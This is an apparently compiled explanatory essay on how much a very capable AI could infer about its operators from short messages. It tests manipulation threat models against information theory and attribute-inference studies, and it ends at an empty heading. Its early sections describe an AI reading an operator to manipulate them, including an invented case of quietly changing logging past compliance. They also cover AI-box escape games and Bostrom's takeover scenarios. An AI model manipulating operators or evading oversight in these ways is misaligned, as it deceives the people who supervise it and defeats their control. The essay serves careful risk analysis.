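# How much a superhuman reader could infer about a person from a short text

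## The claim that an AI could read its operators, and how to test it

Attribute inference means guessing a fact or trait of an author from what they wrote. People do this when they read a stranger's letter and picture the writer as old, foreign or cross. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to do it as a by-product of being trained to predict text, because a writer's next words are easier to predict if you can tell what sort of person is writing. The skill has harmless uses, such as explaining gravity differently to a child and to a physics student. But in some accounts of AI risk, a very capable system could read a few messages from the people who run it, work out who they are and what motivates them, and use that to manipulate them.

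"Operator" will mean anyone who runs, instructs, tests or supervises an AI system. Here is an invented message from one:

> The eval run has died at step 400 again, second time tonight. Can you check the config before I restart it? My lead wants numbers for the 9am and I'd rather not be the one explaining this twice. Please don't touch the logging, compliance were very clear about that. Cheers.

The message makes clear that the writer runs technical evaluations, is working in the evening, answers to somebody and has a meeting or deadline at nine. "Cheers", and "compliance were" with a plural verb, suggest Britain or somewhere with similar English, though many people pick up both habits from colleagues. Other guesses are weaker. The remark about explaining things twice could come from an anxious person, a junior one, or a confident one making a dry joke at the end of a long day. There is almost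 no evidence of how the writer votes. The request to leave the logging alone may be sincere, or the writer may be a tester who sent the message to see whether the model obeys that request.

A careful human could infer about that much. To see how much more is possible, we can imagine a superhuman reader, an idealised reader who draws every valid inference a text supports, given all public knowledge. This reader would know how often people of each age, trade and country sign off with "cheers", and would have read everything the same person ever published. It could not recover a fact that left no trace in the text or the public record. Any limit on this reader also applies to every real system. Here, a "short text" means about 500 words or fewer by one person; the message above has fifty.

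### From reading to manipulation

To manipulate an operator this way, a system has to read the text, infer a trait from it, choose an approach that suits the trait, change what the person does, and avoid notice. In the example, the system might conclude that the writer dreads the morning meeting. It then offers a fix that will produce numbers by nine but involves a small change to the logging, which it describes as routine. The tired writer agrees, and nobody in compliance checks the change.

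Reading the text is trivial for a chatbot, but each of the other steps can fail. The operator may not feel the dread the chatbot infers. Even a correct inference may not suggest an approach better than an ordinary good argument, and the operator may ignore a well-aimed approach or report it. If each of these four steps had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed about 40% of the time. That figure is only an illustration, and it understates the risk in one respect, because a system that talks to thousands of operators, or to one operator all day, gets many tries.

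These tests examine whether a reader can infer a writer's traits from text. Researchers can check the inferences against known facts about the writer without manipulating anybody, which is one reason so much evidence exists. Persuasion trials offer evidence on the separate question of how much these inferences matter, since a system might persuade people well without knowing anything particular about them.

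### Who relies on the chain, and for how much

The best-known argument about manipulation through text leaves out the inference step. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was answering people who proposed to keep an advanced AI in sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. He argued that a mind faster and better than a human one could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". His opponents said they could simply refuse to let it out, so he offered them a bet. He would play the AI in a private chat, and the opponent would play the gatekeeper, who alone could let it out. They would talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay if the gatekeeper did not let the AI out. He staked $10 against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and $20 against David McFadzean that July.

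He won both. After the second game he wrote up a protocol, which he says he had already followed as the AI player. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may refuse for any reason or none. Neither side may reveal what was said unless both agree. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky adds that he played three more games after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first of these, lost the next two and then stopped, having won three games out of five. He has disclosed nothing about his method except that it involved no clever trick.

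Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and they are even weaker as evidence about reading people. Since the transcripts are secret, outsiders can't tell whether he won by fitting his words to a particular gatekeeper or with an argument that would have moved many people. He also had information from outside the chat. The second gatekeeper was a known figure in his own community, and before the later games he looked into whether his opponents could afford to lose the money. Two hours of typing also probably produces much more than a short text. The games give some reason to doubt people who are sure that no words could move them, but they don't measure how much one person's words reveal.

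The social manipulation described in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) would require more insight. Bostrom lists it among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, get support and encourage courses of action that it wants. Bostrom includes psychological modelling and rhetoric among the skills involved. He also comes close to describing the superhuman reader when he suggests that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from very little data, for example by learning something about the minds and societies that produced a database about peptide chemistry.

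But one takeover scenario in the same book requires much less of the AI. It needs only one gullible internet user who will accept vials in the post and mix them, and Bostrom remarks that finding and persuading such a person takes only ordinary human skill. An AI that can search the whole internet for someone who suits its plan has an easier task than one that must fit a plan to its operator.

*Superintelligence 8* also quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Davis is objecting to Bostrom's general argument, but his doubt also applies to reading, because a more intelligent reader can learn more from a text only until it has extracted all the information there.

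*Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, states the chain of reasoning explicitly. It argues that someone who keeps up a web of lies over a long period, as a con artist does, must avoid any claim the victim finds unbelievable, because one such claim may end the victim's trust for good. Staying believable therefore takes a strong model of the victim. On this account, reading people helps the system both to choose an approach and to avoid notice afterwards.

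The post starts with guesses about demographic facts because these can be checked against recorded answers, but it treats inferences about a writer's beliefs, personality, credulity and levels of trust as more worrying. It also proposes a general measure of understanding, on which the better a model predicts a user's words, the better it understands that user. The idea is attractive, but a model could score well by learning someone's pet phrases without knowing what would make that person break a rule. The threat model depends on moving from guessing a writer's sex to gauging how easily they could be fooled, and the post leaves that step to future work.

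AI companies' safety frameworks, which list the capabilities that would call for extra safeguards, are less specific about insight. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings during interactions with the model. The wording does not require the model to know anything about the individual.

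Google DeepMind (2026), in a March post that calls the threshold "exploratory", describes a study for measuring the danger. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups in which a model steers them, explicitly or not. Afterwards they measure attitudes and behaviour again. This design detects a shift in opinion whatever caused it, so it can't distinguish a model that sized up each participant from one that gave everyone the same pitch.

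Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates to 17 April 2026, lists harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside cyber attacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Misuse means that a person uses the model against other people. An AI that manipulated its own operators would be a case of misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Under misalignment, the framework lists stealth and situational awareness.

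So if short texts turned out to reveal very little, the argument in *Language Models Model Us* would be much weaker and Bostrom's somewhat weaker, but Yudkowsky's claim and Google DeepMind's threshold would hardly change.

### Scoring a reader

Suppose 100 operators each write one message, and 20 of them are new to the job. A reader goes through the messages and flags the writers it thinks are new.

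| | New to the job | Not new | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as new | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right, here 85 in 100. An accuracy figure means little without the base rate, the share of people who have the trait. The base rate here is 20%, so a reader who flagged nobody would be right 80 times in 100. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of real cases that the reader finds, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Many studies combine precision and recall into a single F1 score, which is 0.67 in this example.

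Whether precision or recall matters more depends on what the reader is used for. A manipulator that acted on every flag would aim four in ten of its tailored approaches at the wrong people, so it should care about precision. A company that screens its users for danger may care more about recall. Precision also drops as a trait gets rarer, even if the reader's skill stays the same, because fewer people have the trait and more people can be flagged by mistake.

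Calibration is the match between a reader's stated confidence and how often it is right. The reader in the table would be well calibrated on its flags if it put 60% on each and badly overconfident if it put 95% on each, but the numbers in the table would be the same either way. Calibration matters to a manipulator because a well-calibrated reader can avoid acting on guesses that are likely to be wrong. *Language Models Model Us* measures calibration and accuracy together using the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probabilities and the truth. It compares the model with a baseline that ignores the text and states each group's share of the population. The paper also tests correcting the model's probabilities afterwards. It notes that a person misusing a model could apply that correction, but that it is less relevant to what the model can infer by itself.

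For traits that come in degrees, researchers usually report the correlation, written *r*, between the reader's scores and the true ones. It runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, *r* for the table is about 0.58. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a reader with an *r* of 0.3 puts only about 60 people in 100 on the correct side of the average, compared with 50 by coin flip.

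### Five targets

"Reading a person" covers several tasks, and a reader may be good at some and bad at others. Facts such as age, sex, home town and occupation are the easiest to score, because the right answer is usually on record. Writers also unintentionally reveal these facts through their spelling, their slang and what they take for granted.

Political leaning is harder to establish. Researchers mostly have to rely on what people say about themselves, the labels mean different things in different countries, and much writing has nothing to do with politics. The message about the failed run is typical of what operators write in that respect, so a test on posts from a political forum would show little about what an AI could infer from operators' messages.

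The personality scores used to check a reader's guesses are themselves estimates. Psychologists commonly score the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. When a reader's judgment differs from the scores, either may be wrong, and even a perfect judge of character would not match the scores exactly.

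Intent is what the writer is trying to achieve. For example, the request about logging could be an instruction or a test. Intent can change from one hour to the next, and people often have a reason to hide it, which is not usually true of their home town. The most trustworthy evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers set the writer's intent and so know what it was.

Inferring identity means naming the writer. Only one of perhaps millions of candidates is correct, so the usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the reader's first guess is right. Success depends heavily on whether the reader has seen other writing by the same person. Knowing the name also helps with the other four targets, because the reader can look up the writer's job, home town and sometimes politics instead of inferring them from fifty words.

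## What information theory and base rates allow

Information theory measures information in bits, and each bit halves the remaining possibilities. In a game of twenty questions, a question that splits the candidates evenly gives one bit whether the answer is yes or no. Twenty such questions can pick out one candidate in about a million. Singling out one of the world's 8 billion people takes about 33 bits, since 33 such questions can distinguish 8.6 billion candidates.

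If a share *p* of people have some feature, learning that a person has it supplies −log2 *p* bits, so rare features supply more than common ones. A privacy primer from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calculates that a star sign supplies 3.6 bits, a birthday without the year 8.5, living in Moscow 9.3, and living in one Louisville zip code with 452 residents 23.8. Bits from separate facts add up only if the facts are unrelated. Someone's star sign adds nothing if you already know their birthday, and if you know only that they were born in December, learning that they are a Capricorn adds 1.6 bits instead of 3.6.

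A few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook calculates that zip code, sex and full date of birth together carry 29.7 bits of information, slightly more than it takes to single out one American. He assumes that the three facts are independent, which isn't quite true, but his result is close to an empirical one he cites. Using 1990 census data, Latanya Sweeney found that those three facts identify 87% of Americans.

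The same arithmetic applies to the invented message about the failed evaluation run. If 10,000 people in the world do that sort of work, the words "eval run" supply nearly 20 of the 33 bits. Slightly less than 1% of the world's people live in Britain, so learning that a random stranger is British would supply about 7 bits. It supplies fewer here, because people who test AI systems are more likely than random strangers to be British. If one in ten of them is, a reader who is sure of the country gains 3.3 bits and still has 1,000 candidates, with little else in the message to separate them. A system that serves one company with 1,000 staff starts with only that many candidates, so it needs just 10 bits to identify the writer.

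### How much of a text is about its writer

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon measured the information in English by asking people to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time. He supplied the right answer after each miss. In one trial the guesser got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right. A character that the guesser can predict holds little information, so Shannon could use the record of hits and misses to calculate bounds on the information per character. When the guesser already knew 100 letters of the passage, the next character held between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, compared with 4.8 bits if all 27 characters were equally likely.

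Running the same guessing game with language models gives similar results. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a figure equivalent to about 3.7 bits per token. Models process text in tokens of three or four characters, so this is again roughly one bit per character.

At that rate 150 words hold about 800 bits, and the fifty-word message about the failed run holds about 270. Only 33 bits are needed to identify anyone alive, but they have to be bits about that person. A record of 800 coin tosses also holds 800 bits, and none of them concern the person who tossed the coin.

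The quantity that matters is the mutual information between the text and the trait, which is the number of bits that the text carries about the trait. To calculate it, start with the trait's entropy, the average number of bits a person would gain by learning the trait outright. Cook (2017), in *Quantifying the information content of personal data*, takes tongue-rolling as an example and supposes that 75% of people can do it. A yes then supplies 0.415 bits and a no supplies 2, for an average of 0.81. Next, work out the average uncertainty that remains after reading the text. The mutual information is the difference:

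I(trait; text) = H(trait) − H(trait | text)

Here H stands for entropy, and the upright bar means "given". A text of any length can carry at most 0.81 bits about tongue-rolling, because that is the trait's entire entropy.

In the earlier table of 100 operators, 20 of them new to the job, the uncertainty about whether an operator is new is 0.72 bits before anybody reads anything. After the reader has flagged some of them, the average uncertainty is 0.51 bits. Although the reader is right 85 times in 100, the flags provide about 0.21 bits per operator, less than a third of the original uncertainty.

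*Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (Sivan and Tsodyks, 2024) gives some idea of what the rest of a text's bits are about. Sivan and Tsodyks took 20 stories that people had told the linguist William Labov about events such as brushes with death. Using a language model, they estimated about 40 bits of information per clause, or 0.9 bits per character. They then had a second model reword each story, and measured how surprising the original wording still was to a reader who already knew the meaning. About half the bits concerned the meaning and half the wording. In one clause, where a boy scout with cramp starts yelling for help, the wording accounted for 14 of the 25 bits.

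Both halves include information that isn't about the teller, so neither measures how much the text reveals about them. The meaning includes personal facts, such as having been a boy scout, but also a great deal about what happened that day. The wording reflects region, schooling and habit, but also choices the same person might make differently next time, such as "yelling" or "shouting". *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) illustrates how little a single word contributes, using a small library of texts by three authors, including Shakespeare and Raymond Carver. The mutual information between words and author was fairly low for all three. A longer text combines many of these small contributions, though they overlap, as a birthday and a star sign do.

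### What better analysis can add

The data-processing inequality is a theorem about the limits of analysis. If a reader computes anything from a text, whether a one-word guess or a thousand pages of reasoning, the result carries no more information about the writer's trait than the text did:

I(trait; analysis) ≤ I(trait; text)

A writer's trait can affect the analysis only through the text, so two writers with different traits who send the same words get the same analysis. *Information mechanics* (2026) makes the general point that internal processing can redistribute information about outside causes but cannot create any.

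The inequality applies to the text and the reader's background knowledge taken together. "Compliance were" suggests Britain only to a reader who has learned, from other people's writing, that British writers often use a plural verb there. A superhuman reader's knowledge lets it use evidence that others overlook. If the public record also includes a blog by the same person, the text needs to supply only enough bits to find the blog, and the reader can get the rest there.

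How much a reader can infer also depends on computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in a modern code. In Shannon's theory, the coded messages carry as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decode them. For any real reader without the key, they carry almost none. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information as how much a text improves the best prediction of a trait that a given class of readers can make. By this measure, processing a text can create usable information, as decoding does.

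*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard theory misses most of what matters about learning. One example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules are short and the training method is simple to describe, so under the standard theory AlphaZero had almost nothing to learn. According to the paper, the same data can look random to one observer and structured to another with more computing power. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), which surveys this work, calls the difference between what data contain and what a limited observer can extract "fundamental".

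The data-processing inequality limits what a superhuman reader could infer, but it doesn't show how close today's models are to that limit. For common traits such as age or region, it seems unlikely that a better model could suddenly read things in everyday messages that nobody reads now. That could happen if the messages resembled coded ones, but cryptographers design codes to keep information out of reach, and nobody writes a note about a failed run that way. The traces of these traits are mostly weak associations between words and groups of people, which language models learn well because they train on so much text. There may be more room for improvement in identifying individuals, which depends on remembering how particular people write.

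### From correlations to bits

If a trait and the reader's scores for it follow a joint bell curve, the correlation *r* between them converts directly into bits:

I = −½ log2(1 − r²)

Knowing the reader's score for a person narrows the range of likely values for that person's trait. The spread shrinks to √(1 − *r*²) of its former size, where *r* is the correlation between score and trait. Each halving of the spread equals one bit of information, so a full bit requires an *r* of about 0.87.

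A second formula gives the share of people whom the reader places on the correct side of the median:

Share correct = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. The two formulas give these values:

| Correlation (*r*) | Bits | Correct side of the median | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 60% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 63% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 70% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 86% | 56% |

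Measured correlations between text and personality mostly fall toward the top of this table. At a correlation of 0.3, a reader who has studied the text is nearly as uncertain about the writer's extraversion as one who assumes everyone is average.

These bits also add up slowly. A reader whose judgements correlated at 0.3 with each of the Big Five traits would gain about a third of a bit in total if the traits were unrelated. Identifying one person among 8 billion from such judgements alone would take nearly 500 unrelated traits. Knowing a writer's workplace or home town helps far more to identify them than a perceptive description of their character.

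A manipulator may care only about extreme cases, such as the most anxious tenth of operators. If a reader with an *r* of 0.3 picks the tenth of people who seem most anxious, about 22% of them will belong to the most anxious tenth. The reader does more than twice as well as random picking but is still wrong nearly four times in five. Whether that is useful depends on how many people the manipulator can approach and the consequences of a wrong guess.

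Xu and colleagues show that *r*², the share of the variation that a reader's scores explain, is a form of usable information for readers limited to simple predictions. An *r* of 0.3 is 9% on that scale. On any scale, the figure describes only the reader's scores, and by the data-processing inequality the text may carry more information than they do.

### Errors that no reader can avoid

Suppose 1,000 people have sent a colleague the words "Cheers, will look tomorrow", and 600 of them are over thirty. A reader who sees only those words does best by guessing "over thirty" every time, and will be wrong for 400 of the 1,000. More intelligence would not help, because both groups sent the same message. Statisticians call this lowest possible error rate the Bayes error.

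Nobody can count cases this way for longer texts, since no two people write the same 150 words, but the principle still holds. Many different people could have written a given paragraph, and the Bayes error depends on how much they differ on the trait. More text by the same person or outside facts, such as the writer's job title, can reduce that error, but more thought about the same text and facts can't.

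A superhuman reader would therefore be unsure about many things. From the message above, its best estimate would be a 60% chance that the writer is over thirty.

Faulty answer keys set another limit, this time on the score that a study can report. People who fill in the same personality questionnaire twice don't give the same answers. The correlation between two such sets of scores, supposing the trait itself has stayed put, is the questionnaire's reliability. If the questionnaire's errors are random, the highest correlation that any reader can show against it is the square root of the reliability:

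| Reliability of the questionnaire | Highest possible *r* |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |

If a measure of extraversion has a reliability of 0.8, a reader who knew everyone's true extraversion would still make estimates that correlate with the measured scores at only *r* = 0.89, and would seem to put about 15 people in 100 on the wrong side of the median.

Questionnaire error does not explain every weak result, though. If a reader's judgments correlate at *r* = 0.3 with a questionnaire whose reliability is 0.8, their correlation with the true trait is about 0.34, which is still low. The questionnaire's reliability also does not set a strict ceiling on how well a reader can predict its scores. Someone who feels gloomy on the day of the study may both write a gloomy text and give gloomy answers, and a reader who picks up the mood will predict part of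 the questionnaire's "error" along with the trait. The study then overstates how well the reader knows the person's lasting character.

### Rare traits and false alarms

Some of the traits that would matter most to a manipulator are rare. Suppose that one operator in 100 would switch off a safeguard if somebody asked nicely, and that a reader can spot such people from their messages with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Sensitivity is another word for recall, and specificity is the share of people without the trait whom the reader correctly leaves alone. For 100,000 operators, the results depend on the base rate as follows:

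| Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18,000 | 8,000 | 69% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |

The reader is equally skilled in every row, but at a base rate of 1%, people without the trait outnumber people with it by 99 to 1, so false alarms outnumber correct identifications by 11 to 1.

An alarm is nine times as likely for a person who has the trait as for one who doesn't, so one alarm multiplies the odds that the person has it by nine, which is worth about 3.2 bits of evidence. Starting from odds of 1 to 999, reaching even odds takes about 10 bits. Three alarms from unrelated tests of this quality would bring the probability to 42%, and a fourth would bring it to 87%. Four messages from the same person don't count as unrelated tests, because a turn of phrase that misled the reader once will probably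 mislead it again.

Averages in bits are also misleading when a trait is rare. Learning that someone has a one-in-a-thousand trait provides 10 bits, but the average over everyone, which is the trait's entropy, is only about 0.01 bits. A study could report that texts reveal almost nothing about the trait on average, even though a manipulator who needs just one susceptible person might benefit from reading them.

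In the bottom row, the reader cuts the number of people to approach for each success from 1,000 to about 112. A fraudster sending free emails to strangers would then need to send only about a ninth as many for each success. An AI looking for such a person among a few dozen operators is in a much worse position. Probably none of them is such a person, nearly all its alarms will be false, and any operator it wrongly approaches may report it.

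### "That Alien Message" and its critics

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that a far better reasoner would extract far more from the same data. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to flicker, one per second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. They stop after 4,194,304 flickers. Scientists notice that the pattern nearly repeats at regular intervals, and over the next ten years they develop rival theories, one of which is that the signal is an image of objects in five-dimensional space. A second batch of flickers then fits small movements of those objects. From a few more batches, ten years apart, the scientists work out much of the physics of another universe.

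The humans in the story represent an AI, and the aliens who run their simulation represent us. The humans eventually work out that they are in a simulation and that the aliens are slow and not very bright. They study the aliens' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access, and get one of them to mix some vials that arrive in the post, much as in the scenario Bostrom later described. Only three days pass for the aliens between the first conversation and the end.

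Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He accepts that there is a limit, because one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit with no correlation to some quantity reveals nothing about it. But he objects to people who hear that a limit exists and assume it must lie near the level of performance they are used to, since something can be limited and still be enormous, as the power of a supernova is.

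The fullest reply is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. He grants that the first few frames would teach an AI a lot. From two frames of a slightly turning apple, it might work out that there are solid objects in three dimensions. A third frame would let it start to work out how things move. But the returns soon diminish, and frame 2,001 contains almost nothing new.

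More seriously, titotal argues that the frames are not enough to settle the question. Newton's law says that masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly draw together, because the pull between them is billions of times weaker than the push of a light breeze. The webcam footage fits equally well with a camera on an accelerating spaceship, or with ground that pulls on everything alike. To choose Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose an unseen object about ten trillion trillion times heavier than anything in view, with its centre millions of times farther away. Physicists needed special equipment that shut out every draught to measure the attraction between ordinary objects. At the end, titotal reveals that his essay's pictures of an apple and grass are computer graphics, whose makers programmed in neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

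Part of this dispute is about wording. Yudkowsky says the AI would *consider* general relativity, while titotal takes him to mean it would think the theory fairly likely. Both accept that data can be irrelevant to a question, but they disagree about how often that happens.

Commenters on *That Alien Message* raised the same issue about people. One doubted that an AI could deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock, since many alien species with quite different minds could have made the same video. Another replied that the physics might offer faint clues to the minds, but that an AI would need more direct data, such as answers to questions, to manipulate anyone.

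An AI reading its operator's messages starts from a much better position than one with a webcam and no knowledge of the world. It has read a large share of what people have written, so it can skip most of the work that Yudkowsky's scientists had to do. But it also faces a different kind of question. The laws of physics are short and govern everything in the picture, so a good reasoner can find them by looking for the simplest theory that fits. No simple theory implies that a particular engineer grew up in Leeds or votes for a particular party. Such facts are close to arbitrary, and a reader can recover them only if they happened to leave a trace in the text. The message about the failed run contains traces of the writer's country and job, but almost no information about their politics.

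Yudkowsky's story gives little support to the idea that a reader could understand somebody from a few lines. His humans study the aliens over an enormous number of frames, and they still need thirty minutes of the aliens' time to learn their psychology and persuade them to grant internet access.

### Estimating the ceiling

We can't calculate from theory how much information short texts carry about a given trait, so we have to estimate it from how well actual readers do. Any real reader's score gives a minimum, because the text must carry at least as much information as the reader extracted. Nobody can measure the maximum directly. Xu and colleagues note that mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate for complicated data, and text is very complicated. Three kinds of indirect evidence help.

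If models improve greatly at other tasks but score the same as their predecessors on a fixed set of texts, the texts may contain little more information about their writers. But this inference can be wrong. Until about 2000, according to Sivan and Tsodyks, the best programs needed roughly 2 bits per character of English, twice what Shannon had estimated from his guessing game with people half a century earlier. Somebody who looked only at the programs might have concluded that English was less predictable than it is. Scores can also level off because of measurement error in the questionnaire used to check the inferences. A reader that levels off at an *r* of 0.84 against a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.7 has reached the questionnaire's limit, and the text may well contain more information.

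Researchers can also vary the length of the text, giving the same reader 50, 150 and 500 words by each writer. If the scores keep rising with length, the shorter texts limited the reader. If they level off early, the trait probably leaves few traces, or else the reader is bad at combining them. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) describes a similar test, which gave four fairly small language models passages of various lengths and measured how well each predicted what came next. On general web pages, predictions kept improving up to about 10,000 characters, or some 1,800 words, with no sign of levelling off, but on poems they did seem to level off.

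One explanation Scheibner and colleagues consider is that each text has hidden features that affect all of it, and that a model estimates these more precisely as it reads. Topic and author could be such features. If so, a model still has a good deal to learn about a text's source after 500 words. They also followed one model through its training. Its predictions from short stretches of text soon became nearly as good as they would get, while its use of long stretches improved much more slowly. Better models might therefore gain more from long records of a person than from single messages, although the experiment tested how well the model predicted text, not traits.

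The remaining kind of evidence is agreement among the best readers. If several strong models, built separately, give nearly the same probabilities for each writer, each has probably used all the available evidence. If averaging their answers scores clearly better than every individual model, none of them used all of it. In the experiment by Scheibner and colleagues, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly when given more than 1,000 characters, but they differed noticeably below 100 characters, about the length of a one-line message.

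Agreement between models is the easiest of these signs to misread, because models trained on much the same web pages can pick up the same mistakes. For example, two models that treat every "cheers" as a sign that the writer is British will both mistake an Australian who uses the word for a Briton.

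## Tests on labelled texts: age, sex, place and politics

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues published the first broad test of how well language models infer facts about the people who wrote a text. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 users of the discussion site Reddit and gave each user's comments to nine models, which had to guess eight attributes, such as age, sex, income and place of residence. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, got 85.5% of the scored answers right with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. It read about eleven comments per person, so these figures apply to several comments by the same person, not a single message.

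In the paper's opening example, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at a nasty junction "waiting for a hook turn". In a hook turn, a driver who wants to turn right pulls over to the left and waits there for the lights to change. The manoeuvre is typical of Melbourne, and GPT-4 named the city, citing the hook turn. A reader making the same inference has to notice that the phrase is unusual, which many people who have never driven in Melbourne would miss. The reader also has to know where drivers use hook turns and recognise that someone who meets one on every commute lives there. About 5 million of the world's 8 billion people live in Melbourne, so a reader who is sure of the city gains more than 10 bits of information from two words.

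GPT-4's accuracy varied a good deal between attributes:

| Attribute | Share of the 520 users with a label | GPT-4's first guess right, where scored |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 60% | 97.8% |
| Place of residence | 48% | 86.2% |
| Relationship status | 32% | 91.5% |
| Age | 29% | 78.3% |
| Education | 24% | 67.8% |
| Occupation | 15% | 71.6% |
| Income | 10% | 62.5% |
| Place of birth | 10% | 92.7% |

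### Where the labels came from

The middle column is as important as the last one. Reddit does not publish its users' ages or incomes, so Staab and colleagues labelled the profiles themselves. They read every profile, which took about 112 hours, and recorded each attribute they could infer, how certain they were and how hard the inference was. They could see the forum names and could use a search engine for the hardest cases. They had also restricted the comments to 381 forums where people were likely to reveal these attributes.

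With eight attributes and 520 users, there were 4,160 facts to find. The researchers found labels for 1,184 of them, or 28%, and scored the models on the 1,066 they were at least "quite certain" about. The 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agrees with a careful human when that human has found a clue. If every unscored fact counted as a miss, GPT-4 would have about 911 right answers out of 4,160, or 22%. That figure is too low, because GPT-4 could guess the sex of an unlabelled user correctly at least half the time. But for place of residence, where lucky guesses are rare, GPT-4 was shown to be right for only about 200 of the 520 users, or 38%, even though the forums were chosen for being revealing.

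An answer key of this kind can also contain the same mistakes as the model's answers. A hasty labeller and a hasty model might both label a woman as a man because she mentions her wife, and the model's answer would be marked correct. However, 51 labels relied on forum names that the models never saw, such as the name of a forum about Houston, and GPT-4 inferred many of those answers from the comments alone.

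Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser, which blanked out the places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on place of residence fell from 86% to 55%. Across the attributes the tool covers, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest clues, which were mostly plain statements, but only from 78% to 64% on clues of medium difficulty. Such a tool would miss a mention of a hook turn because it isn't a place name. The drop was smallest for the hardest clues, from 69% to 62%, but those percentages match 9 and 8 right answers out of 13, a difference of one.

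### Texts that nobody chose for their clues

The 2024 MATS post that compares manipulative AI to con artists also reports an experiment with a better answer key, because the writers had supplied the facts themselves. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, read about 300 words from each of several hundred profiles on the dating site OkCupid. It then chose between fixed answers:

| Attribute | Accuracy when ignoring the text | GPT-3.5's accuracy |
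|---|---|---|
| Sex | 50% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| Education | 56% | 79% |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% |
| Age (30 or under, or over 30) | 53% | 66% |

The result for sexuality shows how ignoring base rates can make a reader less accurate. Since 93% of the writers had said they were straight, a reader who always guessed "straight" would have beaten GPT-3.5 by 26 percentage points. On age, GPT-3.5 guessed which side of 30 a writer was on somewhat more accurately than chance, but its stated probabilities were slightly worse than the population shares. Correcting those probabilities afterwards made them clearly better than the population shares, but raised accuracy only from 66% to 67%.

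The age test was hard because most people on the site were fairly young, so many were close to the dividing line, and a reader who took a woman of 31 for 29 got no credit. Some users of dating sites also lie about their age. Dating profiles are otherwise easy material, since people write them to describe themselves. As a check, the MATS researchers used essays that school students had written on set topics, and accuracy on sex fell from 90% to 80%. It had fallen only two points when they left out dating profiles with words that gave away the writer's sex. A writer's sex evidently shows in ordinary prose, even when the writer is discussing something else.

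RedDust is a collection of Reddit posts labelled using users' statements about themselves. *The Neighborhood* (Yu, Símon and Wilson, 2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o read 100 of these posts, one at a time. It identified the writer's sex correctly in 76% of cases and chose the correct one of five age bands in 41%. With so few posts, either figure could easily be off by eight or ten percentage points.

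They also trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, on the same collection. It scored 72% on sex and 66% on age, where GPT-4o scored 41%. The gap on age is probably partly because RoBERTa was trained on about 3,000 posts labelled with their writers' ages and so could learn how old Reddit users tend to be, while GPT-4o was given only the list of age bands. But GPT-4o's wrong answers were often closer to the right band than RoBERTa's. A superhuman reader would have both advantages, so a single post allows accuracy on age well above 41%.

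### Have newer models closed the gap?

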